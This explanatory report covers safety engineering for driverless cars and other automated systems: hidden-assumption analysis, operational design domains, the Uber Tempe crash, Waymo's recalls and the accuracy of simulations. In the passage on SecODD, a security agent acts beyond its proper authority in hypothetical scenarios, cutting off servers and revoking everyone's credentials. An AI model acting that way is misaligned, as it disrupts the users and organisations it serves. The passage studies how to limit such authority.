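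Harel and colleagues also sort hidden assumptions by who is unaware of them. Some are known to everyone on the project but missing from the documents, and an analyst can find these by asking. Others are written in code or papers that some affected people never see, and an analyst can find these by reading. The hardest to find are those nobody on the project is aware of. Four methods for finding them can be tried on the school bus case, though hindsight makes the assumption look easier to find than it would have been in August 2025.

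### Fault trees that extend beyond the sensors

A fault tree starts with a harmful event and works backwards through everything that could cause it. Analysts give each basic cause a failure rate and combine the rates to estimate how often the event will occur. The tree usually stops at the sensors, so it covers a broken wheel sensor but not a working sensor on a wheel that is sliding.

Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues extend the tree with their six-variable model, which describes how information passes from the world into the software and how the resulting action passes back out.

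| Variable | Meaning | Warsaw landing | School bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | What the designers really want to know | The aircraft is moving along the runway | Children are getting on or off |
| *m* | What the sensors observe | The wheels are turning | The red lights are flashing and the arm is out |
| *i* | What the sensors report | Measured wheel speed | Camera data |
| *o* | What the software commands | Activate reverse thrust | Hold the brakes |
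| *c* | What the equipment does | Reverse thrust is on | The brakes are on |
| *d* | What should happen in the world | The aircraft slows down | The car stays where it is |

The software's job is to turn *i* into *o*. The other four steps between rows are assumptions about things outside the software: that *m* reflects *r*, that *i* corresponds to *m*, that *o* produces *c*, and that *c* achieves *d*. The analysts write down all four. They then build the tree backwards from a failure of *d*, such as "the car drives past a bus that is loading", and include the failure of each assumption as a possible cause. At Warsaw, the assumption that *m* reflects *r* failed.

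Waymo's defect was inside the software, between *i* and *o*. The method could still find it if the analysts divided the software and treated the prediction part as another sensor, since the model allows longer chains of variables. They would then have to write down the assumption that the predicted intention matches the real one and ask what happens when it does not. They would also need to notice that the make-way feature can move a car that has stopped for a bus, which could be difficult because that feature serves a different requirement and its diagram might be kept separately.

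Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on a cruise control that adapts to the vehicle ahead. The ordinary tree, for unintended braking, gave 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ events per hour, or one in about 490,000 hours. The extended tree, for an unintended loss of speed, gave 2.02 × 10⁻⁴, or one in about 5,000 hours. Nearly all of the hundredfold increase comes from two assumptions, each with an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour: that the car's measured course shows its lane, and that the measurements of the vehicle ahead show that vehicle's lane. On a bend, two cars that are both close to the line between their lanes can seem to be in the same lane.

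One of the three authors estimated the rates from experience in the car industry, so the increase is also an estimate. If that author had chosen 10⁻⁷ for the two assumptions, the total would have risen by only about a tenth. The comparison is more useful as a guide to what engineers should measure. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, does not count faults in the surroundings, so a manufacturer could meet its numerical target without estimating how often lanes are misread on bends.

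### Looking for obstacles

In obstacle analysis, analysts start from a goal and look for what could prevent it. For the school bus, the goal is that the car stays stopped while children get on or off. Analysts divide this into smaller goals, such as detecting the bus's signals and braking for as long as they are active, and add the assumptions these need, such as that the signals are visible. Then they look for conditions that would defeat each goal or assumption. A lorry might hide the stop arm, low sun might wash out the lights, or another feature of the software might make the car move. Waymo met the last of these obstacles, but analysts can find it with this method only if one of them thinks of it.

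Bennaceur and colleagues rely less on imagination by working backwards from failures found by simulator search to the obstacle behind each group of failures. Their pedestrian detector was trained on a general collection of photographs. With weather and clothing contrast held constant, it detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking. In moderate fog, it missed the children in every run, with five runs for each type of pedestrian. The researchers grouped the failures under three obstacles: small apparent size, poor contrast with the background, and poor visibility. The goal had depended on pedestrians being visible, an assumption nobody had defined precisely enough to test.

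They then tried several repairs.

- Training the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children reduced collisions in the scenarios that had failed from 100 percent to zero in normal weather. In the fog, successful braking rose from zero to 100 percent.
- Training it on only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Without any retraining, they made the car brake gently once the detector was 30 percent confident and fully above 85 percent. Collisions with children fell from 100 percent to 8 percent, or two of 25 runs.
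- A larger network was more accurate overall, but the car still braked too late at short distances.

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger network's computing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. At 50 km/h a car travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so the late braking may have another cause. Finding a failure in a simulator does not show which assumption produced it.

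The researchers do not claim that their results prove the framework better than other ways of working, since they did not compare it with any and the same repairs might have worked without it. They also grouped the failures by hand and involved no outside users or practitioners. The experiments did not include a pedestrian who falls or a dog that runs into the road, and the search could not find failures in situations it did not simulate. A search of this kind would therefore have found Waymo's defect only if the simulator had run the prediction software and the make-way feature together, in scenarios with school buses.

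### Following the control loops

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues contrast it with fault trees, which explain an accident as a series of failures. In STPA, an accident can also come from parts that all work but interact badly.

Analysts begin with the harm they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to it. They draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including people, and the information each receives in return. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons why each of these dangerous cases might happen.

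In the school-bus example, "drive on" is dangerous while the stop arm is out. The driving software might still give this command if information from the prediction software indicates that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The analysts therefore find the assumption between the two components without supposing that anything has broken. The same diagram would contain the remote assistant, whose "No" also leads to "drive on". The analysts would have to ask what the assistant can see and how much time the assistant has to answer.

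STPA depends on the diagram, so if nobody draws the make-way feature as a source of commands, the analysts will not ask about it. STPA also does not estimate how often a dangerous command will occur, so it cannot by itself show which of a hundred possible causes deserves attention first. An analysis finished in July 2025 would have described predictions that Waymo replaced in August. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues thought STPA fitted their six-variable model better than fault trees do, but they extended fault trees because industry already uses them widely. They left a comparison of the two for later work.

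### Generating questions from the design

Harel and colleagues propose going through design documents systematically and turning their structure into questions. If a design puts things into separate categories, the reviewer asks whether something can belong to more than one. For example, a traffic simulation may distinguish road users from stationary obstacles such as houses, but a house on the back of a lorry is both. If a design treats a change as instantaneous, the reviewer asks what happens halfway through. The reviewer also asks whether a list of states is complete and what a component's interface leaves out.

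For Waymo's software, the question about categories would be whether a vehicle can be both one the car must make way for and one it must stop for. A school bus belongs to both categories. A reviewer who saw this would look for the rule that decides between the two duties, and Waymo's fix supplied such a rule.

The useful question would be hard to pick out, because a design with 200 categories has 19,900 pairs and most questions about them would waste time. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the full list may be unmanageable for a large system, and suggest sampling it, concentrating on suspicious parts and getting help from people. They add that a hidden assumption can be harmless or even useful, because it keeps a design simple and cheap, so exposing every assumption would also have drawbacks.

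Harel and colleagues hope that software can eventually do much of the work of finding unstated assumptions by comparing a design with general knowledge of its field. In 2023 they tested parts of this idea on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. When they asked for the assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum, it listed thirteen, including a rigid rod and no friction. It omitted that the pivot stays fixed in space and that the pendulum swings in a single plane, but answered correctly when asked about these two points directly. They turned the omissions into questions to ask about any system: which points are fixed, and in how many dimensions does the problem take place?

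These were single demonstrations, with no set of known assumptions to score against and no comparison with human reviewers, so they do not show what share of hidden assumptions such a tool would find. A pendulum is also an easy case because many textbooks cover its assumptions, while none covers how one company's make-way feature depends on its prediction software.

If a system keeps changing, its assumptions need to be checked again. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that engineers explicitly record important assumptions, monitor them and version them, as they do with code. If Waymo's engineers had recorded that the make-way feature relied on the predictions, the August release would have given them a reason to retest the feature, even though they had not set out to change it.

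## How is the scope of operation drawn, and what falls outside it?

Developers of driverless cars record many of their assumptions about the car's surroundings in one document, the operational design domain (ODD). Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote the definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. Under that definition, an ODD can restrict the environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

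To write an operational design domain (ODD), engineers choose attributes such as speed or rainfall, give each one a range of permitted values, and add exclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the limits Uber set in this way for the self-driving cars it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

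| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Roads that Uber had mapped in advance | All other roads |
| Road type | Urban and rural roads | Highways |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Anything faster |
| Weather | Most conditions | Heavy rain and snow |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Accumulated snow |
| Light | Day, twilight and night | Nothing |

The automated mode would start only on a mapped route. The operator in the car had to observe the other limits, such as those on weather.

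Several organisations publish lists of attributes for developers to start from. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's first policy on automated vehicles listed the speed range, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts attributes into scenery (such as junctions and lane markings), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any AI-based system and for the learned components inside it, so a network that finds the runway in a camera image would have its own ODD.

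Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which contains the attributes and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the attributes affect one another. For example, an ODD might permit both fog and a speed of 100 km/h, but not 100 km/h in fog. Some ranges are easy to state, but the relations are much harder. Christensen and colleagues consider them almost impossible to define beforehand where they depend on something as complex as the weather.

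### How many situations does a short list contain?

Suppose engineers describe a car's surroundings with ten attributes: road type, speed limit, light, rain, road surface, visibility, traffic density, lane markings, gradient and roadworks. If each has four possible values, the number of combinations, or cells, is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

Spending one minute in each cell would take about two years of nonstop driving. Some cells are impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road, and a small share of the others probably accounts for most driving. But the engineers still have to decide which cells they can ignore.

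Exclusions reduce the number of cells less than one might expect. If the engineers exclude the heaviest of the four kinds of rain, three quarters of the cells remain. If they exclude it only in darkness, they remove one cell in sixteen. The second rule keeps the car more useful, but someone has to judge both the rain and the light to know whether the car may drive.

An attribute that the engineers forgot leaves no empty row in their table. If they forgot standing water, and it too has four levels, then each of their million cells contains four different situations, and a test drive in one of them would appear to cover all four.

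The cells also contain only conditions, while accidents involve events. Christensen and colleagues call a snapshot of the conditions a scene, and a series of scenes a scenario. Even if only four things could happen each second, ten seconds of driving could unfold in 4¹⁰ ways within every cell, giving more than a trillion scenarios across all the cells. An ODD can state that pedestrians may be present, but usually not where they will walk or how the car should respond. Engineers put those details in scenarios and requirements, and the people who write these may not be the ones who wrote the ODD.

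According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 involved a car that was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. A list of operating conditions could include "officer directing traffic", but few people would think to add "officer disappears from view halfway through".

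### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, within the speed limit, on a mapped route, and the road was dry and lit. Uber's operational design domain (ODD) permitted driving in all these conditions, and the company's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

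The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
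| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been. It then treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification stayed the same for the next measurement, the software added a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane, so in neither case did the software predict that she would cross the road.

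The software also had no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The software's scope therefore omitted a situation that people at Uber knew about. Test-car operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing between junctions, and Uber's training course prepared operators for it.

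Uber also assumed that the operator could take over in an emergency, which mattered from 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Because Uber was concerned about violent braking for false alarms, the software delayed braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

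The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the actual impact until it reached her, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes need to build up force.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of the remaining one.

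The omission and the assumption need different fixes. Better predictions might have let the software brake for this pedestrian without help, but an inattentive operator would still have been the only protection against the next event the software could not handle. A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this death, but the software's predictions would have been no better.

Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. It also put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

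Uber also stopped switching off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations with that braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber could not have solved the problem by excluding pedestrians outside crosswalks from the operational design domain. A car can stay off highways, but it can't control where people cross, so Uber would have had to exclude every street where someone might cross outside a crosswalk.

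### Can data show where the boundary lies?

Uber's engineers drew the ODD before the car met the pedestrian, from what they expected to matter. Christensen and colleagues, who work mainly at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving the ODD afterwards from recorded operation. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. The method then gives any other condition *x* a score for its closeness to each anchor. With a single attribute, the score for anchor *i* is

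αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−*d*²/2),

where *d* is the distance from *x* to the anchor, measured in units of a width that the method chooses from the data. The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The method combines the scores as

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

and counts *x* as inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold.

Suppose an aircraft has records at altitudes of 1,000 and 1,200 metres, and the width is 100 metres. An altitude of 1,100 metres is one width from each record, so each score is about 0.61 and the combined score is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. At 1,500 metres the combined score is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, 1,100 metres is inside the ODD and 1,500 metres is outside. If the engineers also supply conditions they know to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the widths of nearby anchors until those conditions score low enough.

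An operational design domain (ODD) derived from records can capture relations between attributes that nobody has written down. If an aircraft has flown fast in clear air and slowly in mist, a table with one range for speed and one for visibility would also permit flying fast in mist. The derived ODD would exclude that combination, as long as no record lies near it. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks and an aviation case.

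However, someone has to choose which attributes to record and which records count as acceptable operation. The method can't set a limit on water depth if no one measured it. A dense cluster of records also doesn't prove that the system is safe in those conditions. Uber's 50,000 trips would have put North Mill Avenue at night well inside a derived ODD. A derived ODD describes the conditions a system has already encountered, so it is more useful for noticing unfamiliar conditions than for finding dangers in familiar ones.

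Ryan and McDermid suspect that the attributes used to define the scope of operation may be the wrong ones. People describe a street by its layout, weather and road users, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may distinguish situations quite differently. One widely used image-recognition network labelled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog and rain, which are difficult for human drivers, pose the same difficulty for a learned component. The component may also struggle in conditions that a person might not think to list.

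Under one proposal, engineers would design the component with a human-written operational design domain (ODD), then test the trained component to find where it actually works. The result would guide the safety analysis and the design of runtime monitors. Engineers would retrain the component only to close gaps that are serious and that the rest of the system cannot handle more effectively.

The simulator search by Bennaceur and colleagues resembles this on a small scale, but it covered only features that people had chosen. Ryan and McDermid want a description of what the component itself distinguishes, which somebody would have to translate into terms safety analysts can use. Retraining could also move the boundary and force the analysts to start again. Ryan and McDermid present their proposal as a position, without experiments, and say they are unsure how feasible it would be.

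### A flood inside the approved scope

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), described the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. The filing does not give a cause. In Tempe the software had failed to recognise what was in front of the car, but here it had the relevant information and responded wrongly.

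For the school-bus recall, Waymo had changed how its cars behave, but this time it first restricted where and when they drive. On the day of the accident, it narrowed the approved scope of operation to exclude more of the conditions in which a car is likely to meet a flooded higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and map changes, which it called an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

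A month later, on 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a flood warning, watch or advisory, and Waymo's own triggers had not taken effect either, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo said that weather-service alerts were only one of its inputs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) notes that the company did not answer a reporter's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

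The burst main is a good test of the interim remedy because it floods a road without rain. The weather controls respond to rain or a forecast of rain, which is a proxy for water on the road, much as the turning wheels were a proxy at Warsaw. Map changes help in places that flood often, but not in a street that has never flooded before.

Seven months after the accident, press reports still described only the interim remedy. On 23 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned the tighter weather constraints and the software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on, but no final remedy. Waymo had suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service that morning because of expected flooding. Several of its cars had stalled on the streets during heavy rain the week before. The reports do not show whether a Waymo car would now stop for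 deep water on a faster road.

### What does narrowing the scope buy, and what does it cost?

Narrowing the scope of operation is quick. Waymo restricted its whole affected fleet within a day, whereas changing how a car responds to water takes development and testing. Narrowing can also prevent a large share of the accidents. Suppose a fleet meets 100 impassable floods a year and drives into 20 of them. If weather controls keep the cars away from 90 of the floods, the fleet meets ten and, at the same rate, drives into two. With a software update that halves the failure rate but no narrowing, the fleet would drive into ten.

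But the ten remaining floods will tend to be sudden ones, because weather controls mostly prevent encounters that somebody can forecast. If sudden floods are also harder for the car to judge, the fleet may drive into more than two of them. Each remaining encounter is at least as dangerous as before, because the car's behaviour has not changed.

The loss of usefulness is easier to see. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It had already suspended its San Antonio service in late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo's cars provide more than half a million trips a week, and during a suspension people who rely on them have to find another way to travel, probably at short notice and in bad weather.

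Some of those people will go by car with a human driver. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers do. If that also holds in heavy rain, suspending the service makes some journeys more dangerous, and it improves safety overall only if it prevents more harm from flooding than it adds. A suspension probably improves safety when a city is about to flood, but stopping the fleet for every shower might not.

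Caution can also cause trouble. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* cites witnesses who said that a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at some water in early May while human drivers in the next lane passed through easily. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a car that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk in San Francisco in November, forcing other drivers to go round it. A stationary car can still be swept away if the water rises, and it may block an ambulance.

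Pulling over does not always work. A reporter riding through Atlanta's floods said that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a church car park that was also flooded. Engineers have to check whether a fallback will work in the conditions that make it necessary.

### Who can tell when the system has crossed the boundary?

An exclusion protects people only if the system, its operator or the company can detect that it applies. Waymo's experience with freeway roadworks shows how much this depends on the exclusion's wording. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to help its cars better detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again,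 began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The problem recurred between 1 October and late November, when 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its scope of operation to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways across the United States. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

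"No freeways" is a simple rule to apply, because the car's map shows which roads are freeways. "No closed lanes" is much harder. Either someone has to tell Waymo about the closure in time, or the car has to recognise the signs and cones, which is what the cars had failed to do. An exclusion adds little protection if the system needs the faulty ability to notice that the exclusion applies. The broader rule is more reliable and costs the company far more. (How a system can monitor its ODD while it runs is a subject of its own.)

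Scope is also difficult to define for software agents, even though weather doesn't affect them. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for agents that defend computer networks. Its four dimensions cover which machines and accounts the agent may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which responses it may use. For example, an organisation might let the agent isolate a test machine but require two people to approve isolating a service that customers use.

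In one scenario, an organisation is moving its data in an approved bulk migration, which the declared operational design domain (ODD) did not list. An agent sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server, as ransomware does when it encrypts files. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software needs, which disrupts a service for customers.

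Adding "no automatic isolation during migrations" to the ODD would not be enough, because the agent must also be able to detect that a migration is under way. Kang and colleagues therefore propose that the agent should advise but not act when information about planned changes is missing, and should require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. The first rule makes the agent more cautious when a condition is unknown, whereas Waymo's weather controls in Atlanta let the car keep driving until a trigger took effect.

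In Kang and colleagues' other scenario, computer clocks drift apart after maintenance. One-time login codes depend on synchronised clocks, so many legitimate logins fail at once. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation, locking everyone out. They worked through both scenarios on paper without measuring a deployed system, so these illustrate how such an ODD could fail but not how often.

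For the lockout, they recommend taking organisation-wide revocation out of the agent's default authority and requiring two people to approve it. The agent could still slow down login attempts or ask users for further proof of identity. A limit on commands is easier to enforce than one on circumstances, because the software around the agent can always check which command it is about to carry out, while the agent may not be able to tell an attack from a drifting clock. The drawback is that during a real attack, an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until two people approve the revocation.

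## How accurate do models and simulations have to be?

Once engineers have settled a system's scope, they still have to predict what the system will do inside it, and for this they use models. How much fidelity a model needs depends on the question. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a person steps into the road. The simplest model treats the car as a point that slows at a constant rate. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car stops in

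20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

A real car takes time to brake. If the sensors and software need 0.5 seconds to react, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. If the brakes then need 0.3 seconds to reach full force, the total stopping distance is about 38 metres. On a wet road, where the brakes may manage only 4 m/s², it rises to about 63 metres. Whether these differences matter depends on how far away the car detects the person.

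| Model | Stopping distance | Detection at 30 m | Detection at 45 m | Detection at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, dry road | 25 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| With delays, dry road | 38 m | Hits the person | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| With delays, wet road | 63 m | Hits the person | Hits the person | Stops in time |

With detection at 30 metres, the simplest model predicts that the car stops 5 metres short of the person. When the delays are included, the model predicts that the car hits the person at about 41 km/h. With detection at 45 metres, including the delays no longer changes the conclusion, but including the wet road does. At 70 metres, even the simplest model correctly predicts that the car stops in time, although its stopping distance for a wet road is 38 metres too short. The simplest model would also be accurate enough for choosing between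 two sets of brakes with the same delays, because the delays add nearly the same distance to both.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety rule for a mobile robot that, while running, compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. If the robot's braking model underestimates the braking distance, the robot brakes too late even though the laser works perfectly.

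### Where does a model stop being valid?

The braking formula holds only while the car slows at a constant rate. A downhill slope of 5 percent reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and on deep water the tyres can lose contact with the road, so no single grip value describes the stop. Engineers compare predictions with measurements to find a model's valid range, which is the set of conditions in which it predicts well enough. If they have measured only dry stops from 50 km/h, they need a separate reason to trust the model at 130 km/h in the rain.

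The range in which a simulation is accurate can also have unexpected gaps. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy meant to behave like that particular car, by sending both the same steering commands. In right turns, the physical car's turning radius was 1.14 metres and the twin's was 0.16 metres smaller. In left turns, the physical car's radius was 1.79 metres and the twin's was 0.81 metres, or 45 percent, smaller. The researchers suspect that the twin was calibrated using right turns. A user who looked only at the simulation could not have known that its left turns were less reliable.

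### What can be wrong in a simulated drive?

A driving simulation combines many models. An error in any of them can cause false confidence, when the car passes a test in simulation that it would fail in reality, or a false alarm, when it fails only in simulation.

- *Vehicle dynamics* covers how the car steers, accelerates and brakes, including its delays.
- *Sensor physics* covers how a sensor turns its surroundings into measurements. For example, rain weakens a laser beam, and some surfaces reflect too little of it to register. Some simulations leave the sensors out and give the driving software the true positions of objects, so they cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the sensors would miss.
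- *Rendered images* can differ from camera images in texture, lighting or road markings. A trained network may react to differences that a person would not notice.
- *The behaviour of other road users* affects how difficult a manoeuvre is. If every simulated driver brakes politely for a merging car, merging looks safe. If the simulator just replays recorded traffic, nobody reacts to the car at all.
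- *The frequency of scenarios* affects any overall failure rate. Suppose a car fails one drive in ten in heavy rain and none otherwise. If half of the simulated drives have heavy rain, it fails 5 percent of them. If only one real drive in fifty does, the real rate is 0.2 percent, even if the simulator reproduces each drive perfectly.

An error in one of these parts matters for a test only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to change the result. In the braking example, a car that detects a person at 40 metres on a dry road stops 2 metres short of them. Another 0.15 seconds of delay would add 3 metres to the stopping distance, and the car would hit the person. A large improvement in the rendering of the sky might not affect the result at all.

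Researchers seldom trace a simulation error through to its effect on safety results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveys 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 measured sensor data or the output of perception software, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A total of 179 studies proposed a way to reduce the differences. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an improvement over an earlier simulator does not show that the remaining error is acceptable.

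### The same tests in simulation and on a track

The most direct way to study fidelity is to repeat simulated tests with a physical vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella did this in *Mind the Gap!* (2021), using a one-sixteenth-scale car and its digital twin on an 11-metre indoor track. They trained three network designs to steer from camera images, each once on laps in the simulator and once on laps of the physical track. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

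The researchers then ran 285 tests in each world, distorting the camera images during the drive with 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also tried adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead the network.

| Change to the images | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 distortions | 88 of 285 | 79 of 285 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
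| Lower image quality or resolution | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Adversarial changes | 4 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The totals for the distortions are close, but only because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. A developer who relied on the simulator would have been too optimistic about changes in lighting and too pessimistic about deliberate attacks. Failures were also worse on the physical track, where the car left the road without recovering in 191 of the 285 distortion tests, compared with 152 in simulation.

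Because each world had its own trained networks, some of these differences may come from the networks rather than the simulator. The physical measurements also relied on a model, because the car could not measure its position on the track. Stocco and colleagues estimated the position with another network, which had an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

In the 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the same driving systems throughout. One was a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, trained on real laps in one room. The other was a conventional system with no learned component, which groups the points from a depth sensor into obstacles and plans a path around them. They ran both in four set-ups:

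- a full simulation;
- a physical car that receives simulated sensor data;
- mixed reality, in which a physical car receives real sensor data with virtual objects added;
- a physical car with real obstacles.

The easy course had obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room where the network had never trained. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

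| System and course | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Conventional, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Conventional, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

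The simulator made the same network look less safe than it was on the hard course and safer than it was in the new room. Engineers could not have corrected its results with a fixed safety margin, because they would not have known in which direction to correct.

The conventional system failed half of its real runs on the hard course and none of the simulated ones. To find out why, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the physical car then completed all eight runs. The failures had come from perception, which the simulator made too easy. A better braking model would hardly have helped, because the simulated braking distance was only 2 centimetres too short out of 18 (12 percent), less than the variation between measurements.

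Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, but it needs a physical car, a room and a camera, so engineers cannot run thousands of copies at once. Each result comes from only three to eight runs, with a toy-sized car, simple courses and a simulator that is not fully photorealistic. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though perhaps of a different magnitude.

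### Simulators that are themselves learned

Developers can address unrealistic images by training the simulator on recordings of real driving. Some neural networks alter simulated images to look like camera images. Others reconstruct a recorded street so that a simulated car can view it from a new position, and others learn from driving logs how other road users move. The simulator then contains machine-learned components itself, and engineers have to judge whether its output is realistic.

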